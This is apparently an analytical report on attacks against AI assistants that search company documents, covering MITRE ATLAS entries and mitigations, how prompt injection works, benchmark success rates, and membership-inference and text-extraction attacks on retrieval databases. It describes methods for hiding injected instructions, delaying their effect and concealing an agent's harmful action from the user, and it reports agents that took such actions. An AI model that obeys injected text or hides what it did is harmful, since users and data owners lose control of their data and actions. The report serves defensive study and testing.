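The choice of entry can also depend on how the assistant retrieves data, which the attacker never sees. If the assistant queries a live mailbox through a tool instead of searching an index, the entry is AI Agent Tools, a sibling of RAG Databases. MITRE used that entry for an exercise in which the security company Radware got ChatGPT to read a connected mailbox. The attacker might type the same request in both situations, so the analyst needs to know how the company built the assistant.

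An attacker who is looking for credentials and finds a password in the assistant's answer has used RAG Credential Harvesting. RAG Databases also applies, because the password came from an indexed document. If the assistant reached the document through a tool, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting fits better, and MITRE's examples for that technique include shared document stores. Logging in with the password is a separate technique, Valid Accounts. An employee who asks an ordinary question about the printer and is shown an administrator's password has not used any of these techniques, but the company has the same problem to fix.

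### Which defences are listed, and where

The short names in the first table stand for these twelve mitigations.

| Short name | Identifier and full name | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Limited publication | M0000 Limit Public Release of Information | Keeping technical details of AI systems out of public documents |
| Storage access control | M0005 Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | Letting only approved people reach stored models and data |
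| Production access control | M0019 Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production | Checking users' identities and monitoring their queries |
| Guardrails | M0020 Generative AI Guardrails | Checking prompts, retrieved text, answers and actions, and blocking or changing unsafe ones |
| Guidelines | M0021 Generative AI Guidelines | Instructing the model, for example, to treat retrieved text as untrusted data |
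| Alignment | M0022 Generative AI Model Alignment | Training the model towards safe behaviour |
| Logging | M0024 AI Telemetry Logging | Recording inputs, outputs and the steps an agent takes |
| Privileged-agent permissions | M0026 Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration | Giving a powerful or shared agent only the access its tasks need |
| Single-user permissions | M0027 Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration | Giving a user's agent no access that the user lacks |
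| Segmentation | M0032 Segmentation of AI Agent Components | Separating tools and data sources with barriers such as sandboxes |
| Validation | M0033 Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components | Checking and cleaning what passes between an agent, its tools and its data |
| Red team | M0035 AI Red Team | Attacking the system with permission to find weaknesses |

For prompt injection, MITRE mostly lists ways to screen text, train or instruct the model, and monitor activity. Input sanitisation falls mainly under guardrails and validation. For theft of documents and passwords, MITRE relies more on permissions, a form of access control. The mitigations differ because an injection has to get text into the prompt, while a theft needs a system that lets the model fetch the file.

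Not every mitigation listed under the parent entry on prompt injection suits every form. MITRE lists production access control as a way to stop attackers from injecting prompts. Requiring a login can keep a stranger from typing into the assistant, but not from emailing an employee whose assistant reads the message. MITRE links access control, guardrails, guidelines and alignment only to the parent entry. Guardrails are still relevant to the individual forms, because MITRE's description of them includes screening users' prompts for injection and retrieved documents for malicious instructions. The parent's list is therefore also relevant to a reader who looks up Indirect injection.

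A team that read only the prompt injection entries would miss some of the most relevant defences, which appear under other entries. MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data has entered the prompt, and gives prompt injection as the reason, but it links this measure to three entries on the misuse of tools rather than to prompt injection. It does the same with human approval of an agent's actions. There is some logic to this, because both measures limit what the model can do after an injection succeeds but don't prevent the injection from succeeding.

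Two entries in the first table have no mitigations, and both gaps look more like omissions than judgements that nothing can be done. Embedded Knowledge is a sub-technique of Discover AI Agent Configuration, and MITRE recommends limited publication for that parent technique and its three other sub-techniques, including Tool Definitions. A published list of the sources a company's agent searches could help an attacker as much as a published list of the agent's tools.

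MITRE lists guardrails as a mitigation for several techniques closely related to Prompt Infiltration, including RAG Poisoning and Drive-by Compromise. Screening a service-desk ticket before a model reads it is a similar measure. The data file has small errors elsewhere, such as a reference to logging that uses the identifier for guidelines, so it could also be missing a few links between techniques and mitigations.

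An entry can also list mitigations that don't cover the case at hand. The only mitigation for Gather RAG-Indexed Targets is to withhold documentation about data sources, indexes and the design of the retrieval system. That helps against the outsider who reads the help page if the company wrote the page, but it can't remove what the assistant's vendor has published or stop the assistant from naming its folders when asked. The two entries that best fit the second of the four cases offer no defence against the question itself. That defence is under a less obvious entry, Discover LLM System Information, where MITRE recommends blocking answers that reveal internal configuration.

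Copies of ATLAS's mitigations go out of date quickly. ATLAS listed 26 mitigations in September 2025 and 37 in July 2026. MITRE created the red-team mitigation on 21 July and revised the ones on limited publication and guardrails ten days later. The July release has one mitigation for Gather RAG-Indexed Targets and two for RAG Poisoning, but an older copy may show none for either.

The lists also don't rank the defences by how well they work. MITRE's notes on the links tend to use phrases such as "can limit" or "can help", without success rates. A long list, like the seven mitigations for prompt injection, might reflect how much attention an attack has had, and a company that adopts all seven isn't necessarily safe.

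### Do the entries overlap too much?

One objection to this part of ATLAS is that it has too many entries for too few attacks. Two analysts recording the same question to the same assistant might file it differently, one under Gather RAG-Indexed Targets and the other under Embedded Knowledge. Counts of incidents by entry would then partly reflect the analysts' habits. A company checking its alarms against the matrix could also conclude that it lacked an alarm for one entry, because it had filed a working alarm under the other.

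The usual argument for separate entries is that each marks a different point at which a defender can act. This works well for the four cases. A company can edit its public help page, filter answers that describe the assistant's configuration, and restrict who can retrieve the salary file. Once somebody has seen a password, the company has to change it, because restricting future searches won't undo the exposure. If a single entry called "RAG database discovery" covered all four cases, a team might do one of these jobs and consider the matter closed.

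MITRE's mitigation lists support the reply when the entries are in different columns and describe different stages. For example, Gather RAG-Indexed Targets and RAG Databases have no mitigation in common. The support is weaker for RAG Databases and RAG Credential Harvesting, which both list the same two kinds of permissions. The credentials entry doesn't list the measure that would set it apart, finding and removing passwords before or after indexing. MITRE's description of guardrails includes detecting and redacting credentials in retrieved text, but MITRE doesn't link guardrails to this entry.

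The reply fails for some pairs of entries that describe nearly the same act. ATLAS has one entry for discovering a system prompt, under Discovery, and another for extracting it, under Exfiltration. According to MITRE, the first attacker wants to understand the system and the second wants to steal valuable text, but both can get the text by asking the model or reading a configuration file. MITRE grades the discovery Demonstrated and the extraction only Feasible, although it seems that a realistic demonstration of one would also demonstrate the other. The two entries also have largely different mitigations, with only guardrails in common.

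The poisoning entries also overlap. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning covers planting content in sources that an agent reaches through a tool, including knowledge bases and search indexes. It is rated only Feasible, while RAG Poisoning is rated Demonstrated. If an agent searches its retrieval database through a tool, the same planted document could fall under both entries. Both list guardrails as a defence, and RAG Poisoning adds only the red team, so a defender would gain little from treating them separately.

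MITRE has started to address this by explaining in the entries how techniques differ. The July text of AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning says that content taken directly from an attacker's website may belong under Drive-by Compromise, and that a malicious tool which alters its own results is a separate technique. It also says that one act can count as both data poisoning and Prompt Infiltration. It does not explain how the entry differs from RAG Poisoning, the comparison people who run retrieval systems are most likely to need.

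On balance, the separate entries for finding sources, fetching documents and harvesting passwords are worth keeping, because each requires different work from a defender. The near-duplicates mostly make it harder to know which label to use. Until MITRE merges them or explains the difference, a team can record every entry that fits and read the mitigations for each. For a question about the assistant's folders, that means looking at three entries in two columns.

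## How does prompt injection work, and how often does it succeed?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email in the same form, and only training leads it to treat them differently. In most tests of recent models, the large majority of single attempts fail. But in tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, the success rate ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 91 per cent, depending on the model, the task and how well the attacker had prepared.

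### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Before the model does anything, software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The whole prompt becomes one long row, $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$. The model uses the whole row to calculate a probability for each token that could come next:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

The application picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the row and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

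The formula has no term for who wrote a token. The labels between the parts of a prompt are usually special tokens, which a careful application stops outsiders from entering, but they are still tokens in the same sequence as the rest. They affect the answer only to the extent that the model has learned to use them.

Training also explains why the model obeys text. It first learns to predict large amounts of writing, in which a request is often followed by something that fulfils it. Developers then train it on requests paired with good responses and reward it for doing what someone asked. This makes the model useful, but also likely to act on anything that looks like a request, wherever it appears in the input. More recent training adds cases where an email or web page contains an instruction and the right response is to continue without obeying it.

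The result can be a strong tendency to ignore such instructions, but this protection differs from the check an operating system makes before opening a file. That check runs in separate code, which the file's contents cannot alter. In a language model, the suspicious text is part of the input to the same calculation that determines whether the model obeys it.

Successful attacks fit this explanation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected successful attacks from a public competition and reran them on a range of models. The most effective kinds, which worked about 30 per cent of the time, imitated other parts of the prompt: separators, messages from the user or the model, and ready-made tool calls. If models had a reliable record of where each token came from, imitating the user would help an attacker very little.

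### The first example and a formal definition

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes the demonstration that gave the attack its name, which Goodside made on 11 September 2022. The developer's part of the prompt contained an instruction to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to disregard that and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's part that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them, but GPT-3 still printed the taunt.

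By the end of that week, prompt injection no longer seemed funny. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote that he could defeat SQL injection and many other attacks but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

In the translation example, the attacker is whoever supplies the text. The risk to ordinary users became clearer once researchers considered attackers who never interact with the application. Dziemian and colleagues trace the formal distinction between direct and indirect injection to papers by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and by Greshake and colleagues in 2023.

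*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gives a definition that covers both situations. The application has a target task, which consists of an instruction $s^t$ and the data $x^t$ it applies to. The injected task is whatever the attacker wants done. A prompt injection attack modifies $x^t$ so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. In Goodside's example, $s^t$ was the instruction to translate, $x^t$ was the text to be translated, and the injected task was to print the taunt.

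This definition lets testers check which task the output accomplishes. It doesn't require harm, so a silly taunt counts. A document that is merely false does not count, because an assistant that repeats its contents is still performing its target task, but on bad data. An example is a planted page that gives the wrong notice period for parental leave.

The words "instead of" describe attacks on AI agents less well. An attacker who wants an agent to leak a file would usually want it to finish the user's task too, because a missing answer would look suspicious. Tests of agents therefore tend to count an attack as successful if the agent performs the injected action, whether or not it also completes the user's task.

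### A harmless injection in the company assistant

Suppose an outsider wants to make the company assistant described earlier tell a joke about penguins.

1. The outsider emails an employee a newsletter about family leave. One sentence in it addresses any AI system using the text and asks for a penguin joke at the end of the answer.
2. That night, the assistant's software adds the email to the retrieval database, odd sentence included.
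3. A week later, the employee asks the assistant how much notice to give before parental leave. The official policy is the closest match and the newsletter comes second, so the software puts both in the prompt.
4. The prompt now contains two requests, one from the employee and one from the newsletter.
5. If the model treats the sentence as reading matter, it gives the notice period and stops. If it treats the sentence as a request, it gives the notice period and then tells the joke.

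The outsider may never find out whether the attack worked, because the joke appears on the employee's screen.

If the assistant is an agent, an attacker can use the sentence to request an action. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to choose a victim.

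### How attackers hide the text

Anyone who opened the newsletter would see the sentence about penguins, but attackers can hide such text from human readers. A person sees the page as displayed, while the software that supplies the model often extracts the characters and discards their colour, size and position. White text on a white background, text in a tiny font and comments in a web page's code are invisible to the person but can reach the model intact. The invisible Unicode characters mentioned earlier have a similar effect.

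An attacker can leave text visible but disguise its meaning by encoding it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, or by using a language that few people at the company know. Large models are trained on many such schemes and can often decode them. The text looks like gibberish to a person, and a filter that searches for particular English words will not find them.

Images can also carry injected prompts, because a model that accepts pictures turns them into vectors and processes them alongside the text. Faint words in a screenshot can therefore act as an instruction. Researchers have also altered the pixels of ordinary-looking pictures to push a model towards a chosen response, though this generally works best with access to the model's internals.

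According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster tells a person a plausible story. An instruction that looks like a routine step in a company procedure contains no strange characters to filter out, and it may differ from a genuine procedure only in who wrote it and why.

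Attackers can also plant instructions that wait for a later message or keyword before taking effect. These work because chat applications normally resend the earlier conversation to the model with each turn, so the planted text is still there when the condition is met. The resulting action can then look like a response to what the user has just typed. An application that drops retrieved passages after each answer is less exposed, unless the model has repeated the instruction in its answer or saved it to long-term memory.

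The attacker may also want to hide the result. Dziemian and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. The agent's log would record what happened, but few users read logs, which can be very long.

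### What the tests measure

An attack success rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model, and developers use several quite different tests. The simplest is a fixed set of attacks, as in AgentDojo, a well-known 2024 benchmark that puts injections in the tool results an agent reads during a task. According to a comparison of benchmarks by Dziemian and colleagues, AgentDojo covers tool use but not coding or operating a graphical interface, does not test whether the attack stays hidden from the user, and is not regularly updated.

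Fixed sets of attacks take few resources to run and test every model on the same attacks, but they go out of date as developers train models to resist them. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September. Low attack success rates on an old benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists new attacks.

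Public competitions avoid this problem by paying people to invent attacks. Dziemian and colleagues analysed one run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, with backing from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Its 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool by attacking 13 models from 2025, without seeing the models' names. The 41 scenarios included 18 with ordinary tools, 15 in coding and 8 in which the agent worked from screenshots. To win, an attacker had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, to give the user an answer that did not reveal it.

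Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low rate for Opus 4.5 looks less reassuring by scenario, because participants found at least one attack that worked against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

The success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, see the response and then choose whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which about 13 per cent succeeded. The requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of cases, but its answer also hid the attack in only about half of those.

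The competition also favoured attackers because they could see the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas an outsider emailing a company would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The paper does not estimate how often attacks happen in ordinary use, and the competition did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

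Gray Swan has continued the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, as well as a larger bug bounty targeting agents in the form customers use.

### Results from September 2026

Gray Swan also turns the competition's successful attacks into a benchmark for newer models. Anthropic reports results for 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they carried over well between models. A single attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1, 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Most others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

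OpenAI used a similar set of 1,810 attacks and reports an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra figure is for a version with safeguards switched on, while Anthropic's figures are for models without protections specific to prompt injection, so it is risky to rank the two companies' models by these numbers.

Even the same model can get different scores. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted attack success rates of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, both within 15 attempts. Both rates were higher by September, probably because the test had become harder, since Anthropic's later results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

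Replaying old attacks doesn't show what a determined attacker could do against a new model, so Anthropic tests this with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. Gray Swan trains Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, and Shade then gets 200 attempts at each one. The table gives Anthropic's results for two models with their reasoning mode on and their injection filters off. In the separate browser test, newer models faced attacks that professional testers had used on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7.

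| Test | Attempts per scenario | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.68% of attempts; 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 90.93% of attempts; 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
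| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 2.09% of attempts; 7 of 110 scenarios |

The two coding rows show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. Opus 5 faced the same 40 scenarios both times, but the rate rose from 2.68 per cent to over 90 when Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers the test with the stronger Shade far more generous to the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers can't practise on the exact situation they will face. That is fair, but the 2.68 per cent also depended on how strong the attacker was.

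The coding figures for Fable 5.1 need a further correction because some of the answers came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's security classifier passes requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in the stronger coding test came through that model, and none worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 56.87 per cent figure is still meaningful because a customer would be exposed to the combined system, but it is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 on its own.

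Results can also differ greatly between tasks. In February, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a coding test, but that the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on graphical interfaces. A model's coding score can therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves when browsing the web.

Not all developers publish comparable figures. VentureBeat compared four companies in June and found that Anthropic relied on Gray Swan's tests and an internal browser test, while OpenAI used an internal test of its connectors. It also found that Google spread its safety information over two kinds of document and that Meta had no system card for a closed model. The September system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to compare because both use Gray Swan's attacks.

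### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A defence that stops 99 in 100 attempts would probably fail against somebody who could send 100 different emails. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent.

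The formula fits published results fairly well for small numbers of attempts, but much less well over longer runs. Opus 5's rate of 0.4 per cent on Gray Swan's benchmark would give 5.8 per cent within 15 attempts, and the reported figure is 4.8 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38 per cent within ten and over 99 per cent within 100.

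The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in about 87 per cent of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or 43 per cent of all scenarios instead of 63. The original Shade coding test is a more extreme case. With 9.26 per cent of attempts succeeding, 200 independent attempts at each scenario should have produced at least one success in all 40, but every attempt failed in nine of them.

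Attempts can also depend on one another. Sending nearly the same text again may fail for the same reason, but an attacker who can see the responses can learn from failures and make later attempts more useful. In the competition, the number of successes for each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. But Anthropic points out that a long series of attempts against a real company gives somebody more chances to notice.

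If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 assistants and it has a 1 per cent chance of working on each, the expected number of successes is ten. That average is the same even if the attempts are not independent, but the spread around it changes. If all the assistants use the same model with the same settings, the email might fail on all of them or work on many.

### Can training remove the weakness?

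People in the field still disagree about whether prompt injection is inherent in language models or something developers can train away. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes both positions. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the problem might never be fully solved. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

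The zero rate depended on two safeguards outside the model, one that screened incoming text and one that blocked dangerous actions. With both turned off, the rate was 3.7 per cent. The result is good news for the product's users, but it does not show that training alone is enough.

The argument that the weakness is inherent starts from the fact that the model receives all its input as a single row of tokens. As long as the model infers who is speaking from the text itself, an attacker can write text that misleads it. A developer could add an unforgeable label to each token to tell the model where it came from, but training would still determine how the model used the label. The model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow one, such as when they ask an agent to install a program using the steps in a file. It then has to judge which instructions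 serve the user's request, and people sometimes get that wrong too.

Experiments by Dziemian and colleagues support this view. One participant wrote a template that told the model it was inside a simulation with a special control panel. With minor changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 benchmark attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. The researchers conclude that the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

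This is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but the weakness may not come from their architecture. Developers train their models on similar text and in similar ways, which could produce the same effect. Attacks also succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one, which counts against a purely architectural explanation. General ability explained little of this difference, since success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The model family mattered more, probably because of how its developer trained it.

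OpenAI's results are the most direct evidence that training helps. The company built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trained its models against it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77 per cent of its indirect ones. For Astra, the failure rate on indirect attacks fell to 0.21 per cent, an eighteenfold improvement in one generation.

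Some of that improvement may be specific to GPT-Red, because OpenAI used the same approach for training and testing. On Gray Swan's attacks, which came from human competitors, the success rate within 15 attempts fell by about a factor of three. This still large gain suggests that some of what Astra learned applies beyond GPT-Red's style of attack. Training a model specifically to resist injection does not always work so well. Meta's SecAlign 70B had such training, but it was in the competition's group of open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

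By 2026, training had made successful injections much rarer, a larger drop than Willison's early posts gave reason to expect. But nobody has shown that the rate stays low once an attacker has time to adapt, and one low rate did not last against the stronger version of Shade.

Fable 5.1 is the best candidate for an exception, because in that test no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.1 per cent. The classifier had also already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have carried the strongest attacks. Training Shade directly against Fable 5.1, with the diversion turned off, would be a better test.

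## How do attackers find out what a retrieval database holds?

Training a model to resist injected instructions does little to protect the documents it searches, because an attacker can learn much about them by asking ordinary questions. Methods range from detecting that a database exists to recovering its text. In laboratory tests, five questions were often enough to tell whether a collection contained a particular document, and 1,000 to 2,000 questions recovered most of the text in collections of 1,000 documents.

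### Public signs

An outsider can start with what an organisation has published. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from company material. Ada Health's symptom checker searches the company's own clinical knowledge base, and Vodafone's customer assistant, SuperTOBi, searches a vector store combined with a graph of linked facts. Users see only a chat window, but anyone who reads about these products learns that a retrieval database exists and roughly what it covers.

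The name of a file an assistant cites can also give away a secret by itself. If the company assistant cites "Leeds office closure, draft 3" in an answer about parking, the user learns about the closure without opening the document. Folder names and dates show which department supplies the collection and how often the software updates it.

A company gains little by keeping the general subject of its database secret. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that starts from a short phrase describing the subject, which product descriptions often supply. They then tested the attack without the phrase, letting the attacker ask one harmless question and condense the answer into three to eight words. Across four collections, the share of documents the attack reached fell by at most seven percentage points, and in one it rose.

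This kind of knowledge mainly helps an attacker choose a target or a place to plant a document.

### Asking the assistant about its sources

The next step is to ask the assistant what it can search. The answer may be wrong, because the model's prompt contains only the few passages from the database that the software fetched for that question. A question such as "which documents do you have?" makes the software look for passages that resemble it. The model may then list the files those passages came from as if they were the whole collection, or invent some.

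Answers about tools are more useful, because the prompt normally includes a tool's description, whatever the user asks. A developer can tell the model not to discuss its sources, and it may comply. The remaining attacks on the assistant exploit the fact that it will still use those sources to answer other questions.

### Testing for one document

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular document is in the collection. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines it as an attack that relies only on the system's observable outputs, so the attacker never sees the index, the search scores or the retrieved passages.

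The attacker needs a copy of the document and uses the attack to learn whether the organisation holds it too. If a clinic's database contains a certain person's record, that person is probably a patient there. A former employee with an old draft of a redundancy plan could find out whether the company had kept it. The test also has legitimate uses. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) point out in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* that the owner of a document could use the test in court as evidence that somebody had loaded the document without permission.

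Researchers first developed membership inference to find out which examples a model had been trained on, relying on models' tendency to be more confident about examples they have seen. For a retrieval database, the method relies on whether the search finds a given document. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system's answers about a document tend to be more accurate and closer to it in meaning when the database contains it. Otherwise, the model has to use related passages or its general knowledge, or reply that it can't answer.

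Anderson and colleagues at IBM used the most direct method. They quoted a document to the system and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the document appeared in the retrieved text. They built one database from medical questions and answers and another from emails from the energy company Enron, storing 8,000 items in each and keeping 2,000 out. On the medical data, Llama 3 answered yes for 95 per cent of the stored items and 20 per cent of the absent ones. Mistral 7B answered yes for 42 per cent and 10 per cent. Flan-UL2, an older Google model, answered yes for every stored item but also for 61 per cent of the absent ones, so a yes from it was weak evidence that an item was stored.

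The direct question is also easy to refuse. When Anderson and colleagues added an instruction not to answer such questions, Llama 3's detection rate on the medical data fell from 95 to 9 per cent. A method published soon afterwards, in *Generating Is Believing* (2024), instead measures how closely the system's output resembles the document. But the output can resemble a document on the same subject even if the system has never retrieved it.

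Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a signal that is harder to suppress. They had a language model read the document and write 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. Each question began with a one-line description of the subject, so that the search would find the document if it was there. A second model answered the same questions with the document in front of it, and the researchers compared its answers with the system's. The score for a document is

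$$S = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{correct answers} - \lambda \times \text{answers of "I don't know"}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for not knowing. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1. A system that gets 27 of the 30 right and once says it doesn't know scores 26/30, or 0.87. One that gets 14 right and gives up on ten scores 4/30, or 0.13. The attacker chooses a cut-off between such scores and treats any document above it as stored.

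Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number of questions to five by making them open-ended. Each answer then contains several statements, and a small language model checks whether the document supports any of them. To test whether the scores depended on retrieval, the researchers asked one model the same questions with retrieval switched off. The scores then distinguished stored documents from absent ones no better than chance.

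| | Anderson and colleagues | Naseh and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per document | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Data | Medical questions, emails | Medical and scientific papers | Medical and scientific papers |
| Stored documents detected | 42–100%, with 10–61% false positives | 26–91%, with 1% false positives | 31–91%, with 1% false positives |
| Detected with 5% false positives | Not adjustable | 51–99.8% | 45–97% |
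| Accuracy | Not given | 84–96% | 73–97% |

A false positive here is an absent document that the test reports as stored. The ranges cover different models and collections. Although the last two columns look alike, the two teams used different search software, and only Naseh and colleagues had the system reword each question before searching. When Nguyen and colleagues limited the older attack to five questions, it detected almost no stored documents at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The older attack was designed for 30 questions, so this result shows that the new attack needs fewer questions, not that the older one fails.

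Naseh and colleagues put the cost of the attacks at only 1.7 cents per document, mostly for writing the questions. *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) has since turned the idea into an exam with multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions about details that are hard to guess, such as dates, thresholds and section numbers.

Naseh and colleagues found that false positives arose when the database held a similar document or the model already knew the answers. When the attack missed a document, the system had usually retrieved it but the model had failed to use it properly. The attack needs material to ask about, so it works poorly on generic documents and on those of two or three lines, which would include many emails.

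### How far to trust a positive result

All three studies tested equal numbers of stored and absent documents. An attacker with a list of candidates will usually face worse odds. Suppose that 10 per cent of the candidates are in the database, and that the test detects 80 per cent of those with 5 per cent false positives. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are stored and the test finds 80 of them. It also wrongly reports 45 of the 900 absent ones. The chance that a positive result is right is therefore

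$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.08}{0.125} = 0.64$$

or 64 per cent. With half the candidates in the database, as in the studies, the same test would be right 94 per cent of the time. With 1 per cent in the database, it would be right only 14 per cent of the time.

The false-positive rate matters so much because most of the items an attacker tests are not in the database. Flan-UL2 detected every stored medical item, but if only 10 per cent of the tested items were stored, just 15 per cent of its positives would be correct. The best result from Nguyen and colleagues was 91 per cent detection with 1 per cent false positives, which would make 91 per cent of positives correct at the same membership rate.

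At 64 per cent, the test would be a weak basis for accusing a named person of being a clinic's patient, but good enough for an attacker deciding which of 125 subjects to ask about next. Repeating the test with new questions is of limited help, because if the database holds a near-copy of the document, they will probably produce the same false positive.

### Recovering the text

Extraction attacks go further and recover text the attacker has never seen. A typical query has two parts. The first steers the search towards passages not yet recovered. The second, which can be a direct prompt injection, tells the model to repeat whatever the search returns.

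The earliest of these attacks used fixed lists of queries, such as passages from web pages or general-knowledge questions. According to *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), many of these queries returned passages the attacker had already recovered. Later attacks used the recovered text to choose the next query. RAGThief had a language model continue each stolen passage and used the continuation to search for more. The attack in *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) built queries around key terms from the stolen text.

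Coşğun and colleagues ran both attacks on five test systems, each with 1,000 documents, and allowed up to 1,000 or 2,000 queries. The attack from *Pirates of the RAG* recovered between 42 and 72 per cent of the documents. RAGThief recovered between 17 and 84 per cent. The lowest figure came from a run that stopped by itself after 350 queries.

Their own attack, SNAPRAG, recovered more on all five systems. It takes a stolen passage and swaps words until an embedding model on the attacker's computer places the result far from the original and from other queries made from the same passage. The altered passage becomes the next query. It may read like nonsense, but the search software still returns the nearest documents, often new ones.

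| Collection | Passages fetched per query | Queries allowed | Documents recovered | Queries to recover half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | 3 | 2,000 | 69.7% | 997 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 2,000 | 68.5% | 942 |
| Mixed subjects | 5 | 2,000 | 79.3% | 453 |
| Covid research | 10 | 1,000 | 92.1% | 219 |
| Scientific papers | 10 | 1,000 | 96.9% | 208 |

A document counts as recovered if the stolen copy overlaps enough with its wording. The two systems that fetched ten passages per query leaked the most text, but they also used a larger model, so the table alone can't show which difference mattered. In one test, however, Yao and colleagues varied only the number of passages, and the share of documents their attack reached rose from about 28 per cent with five passages to over 60 per cent with twenty.

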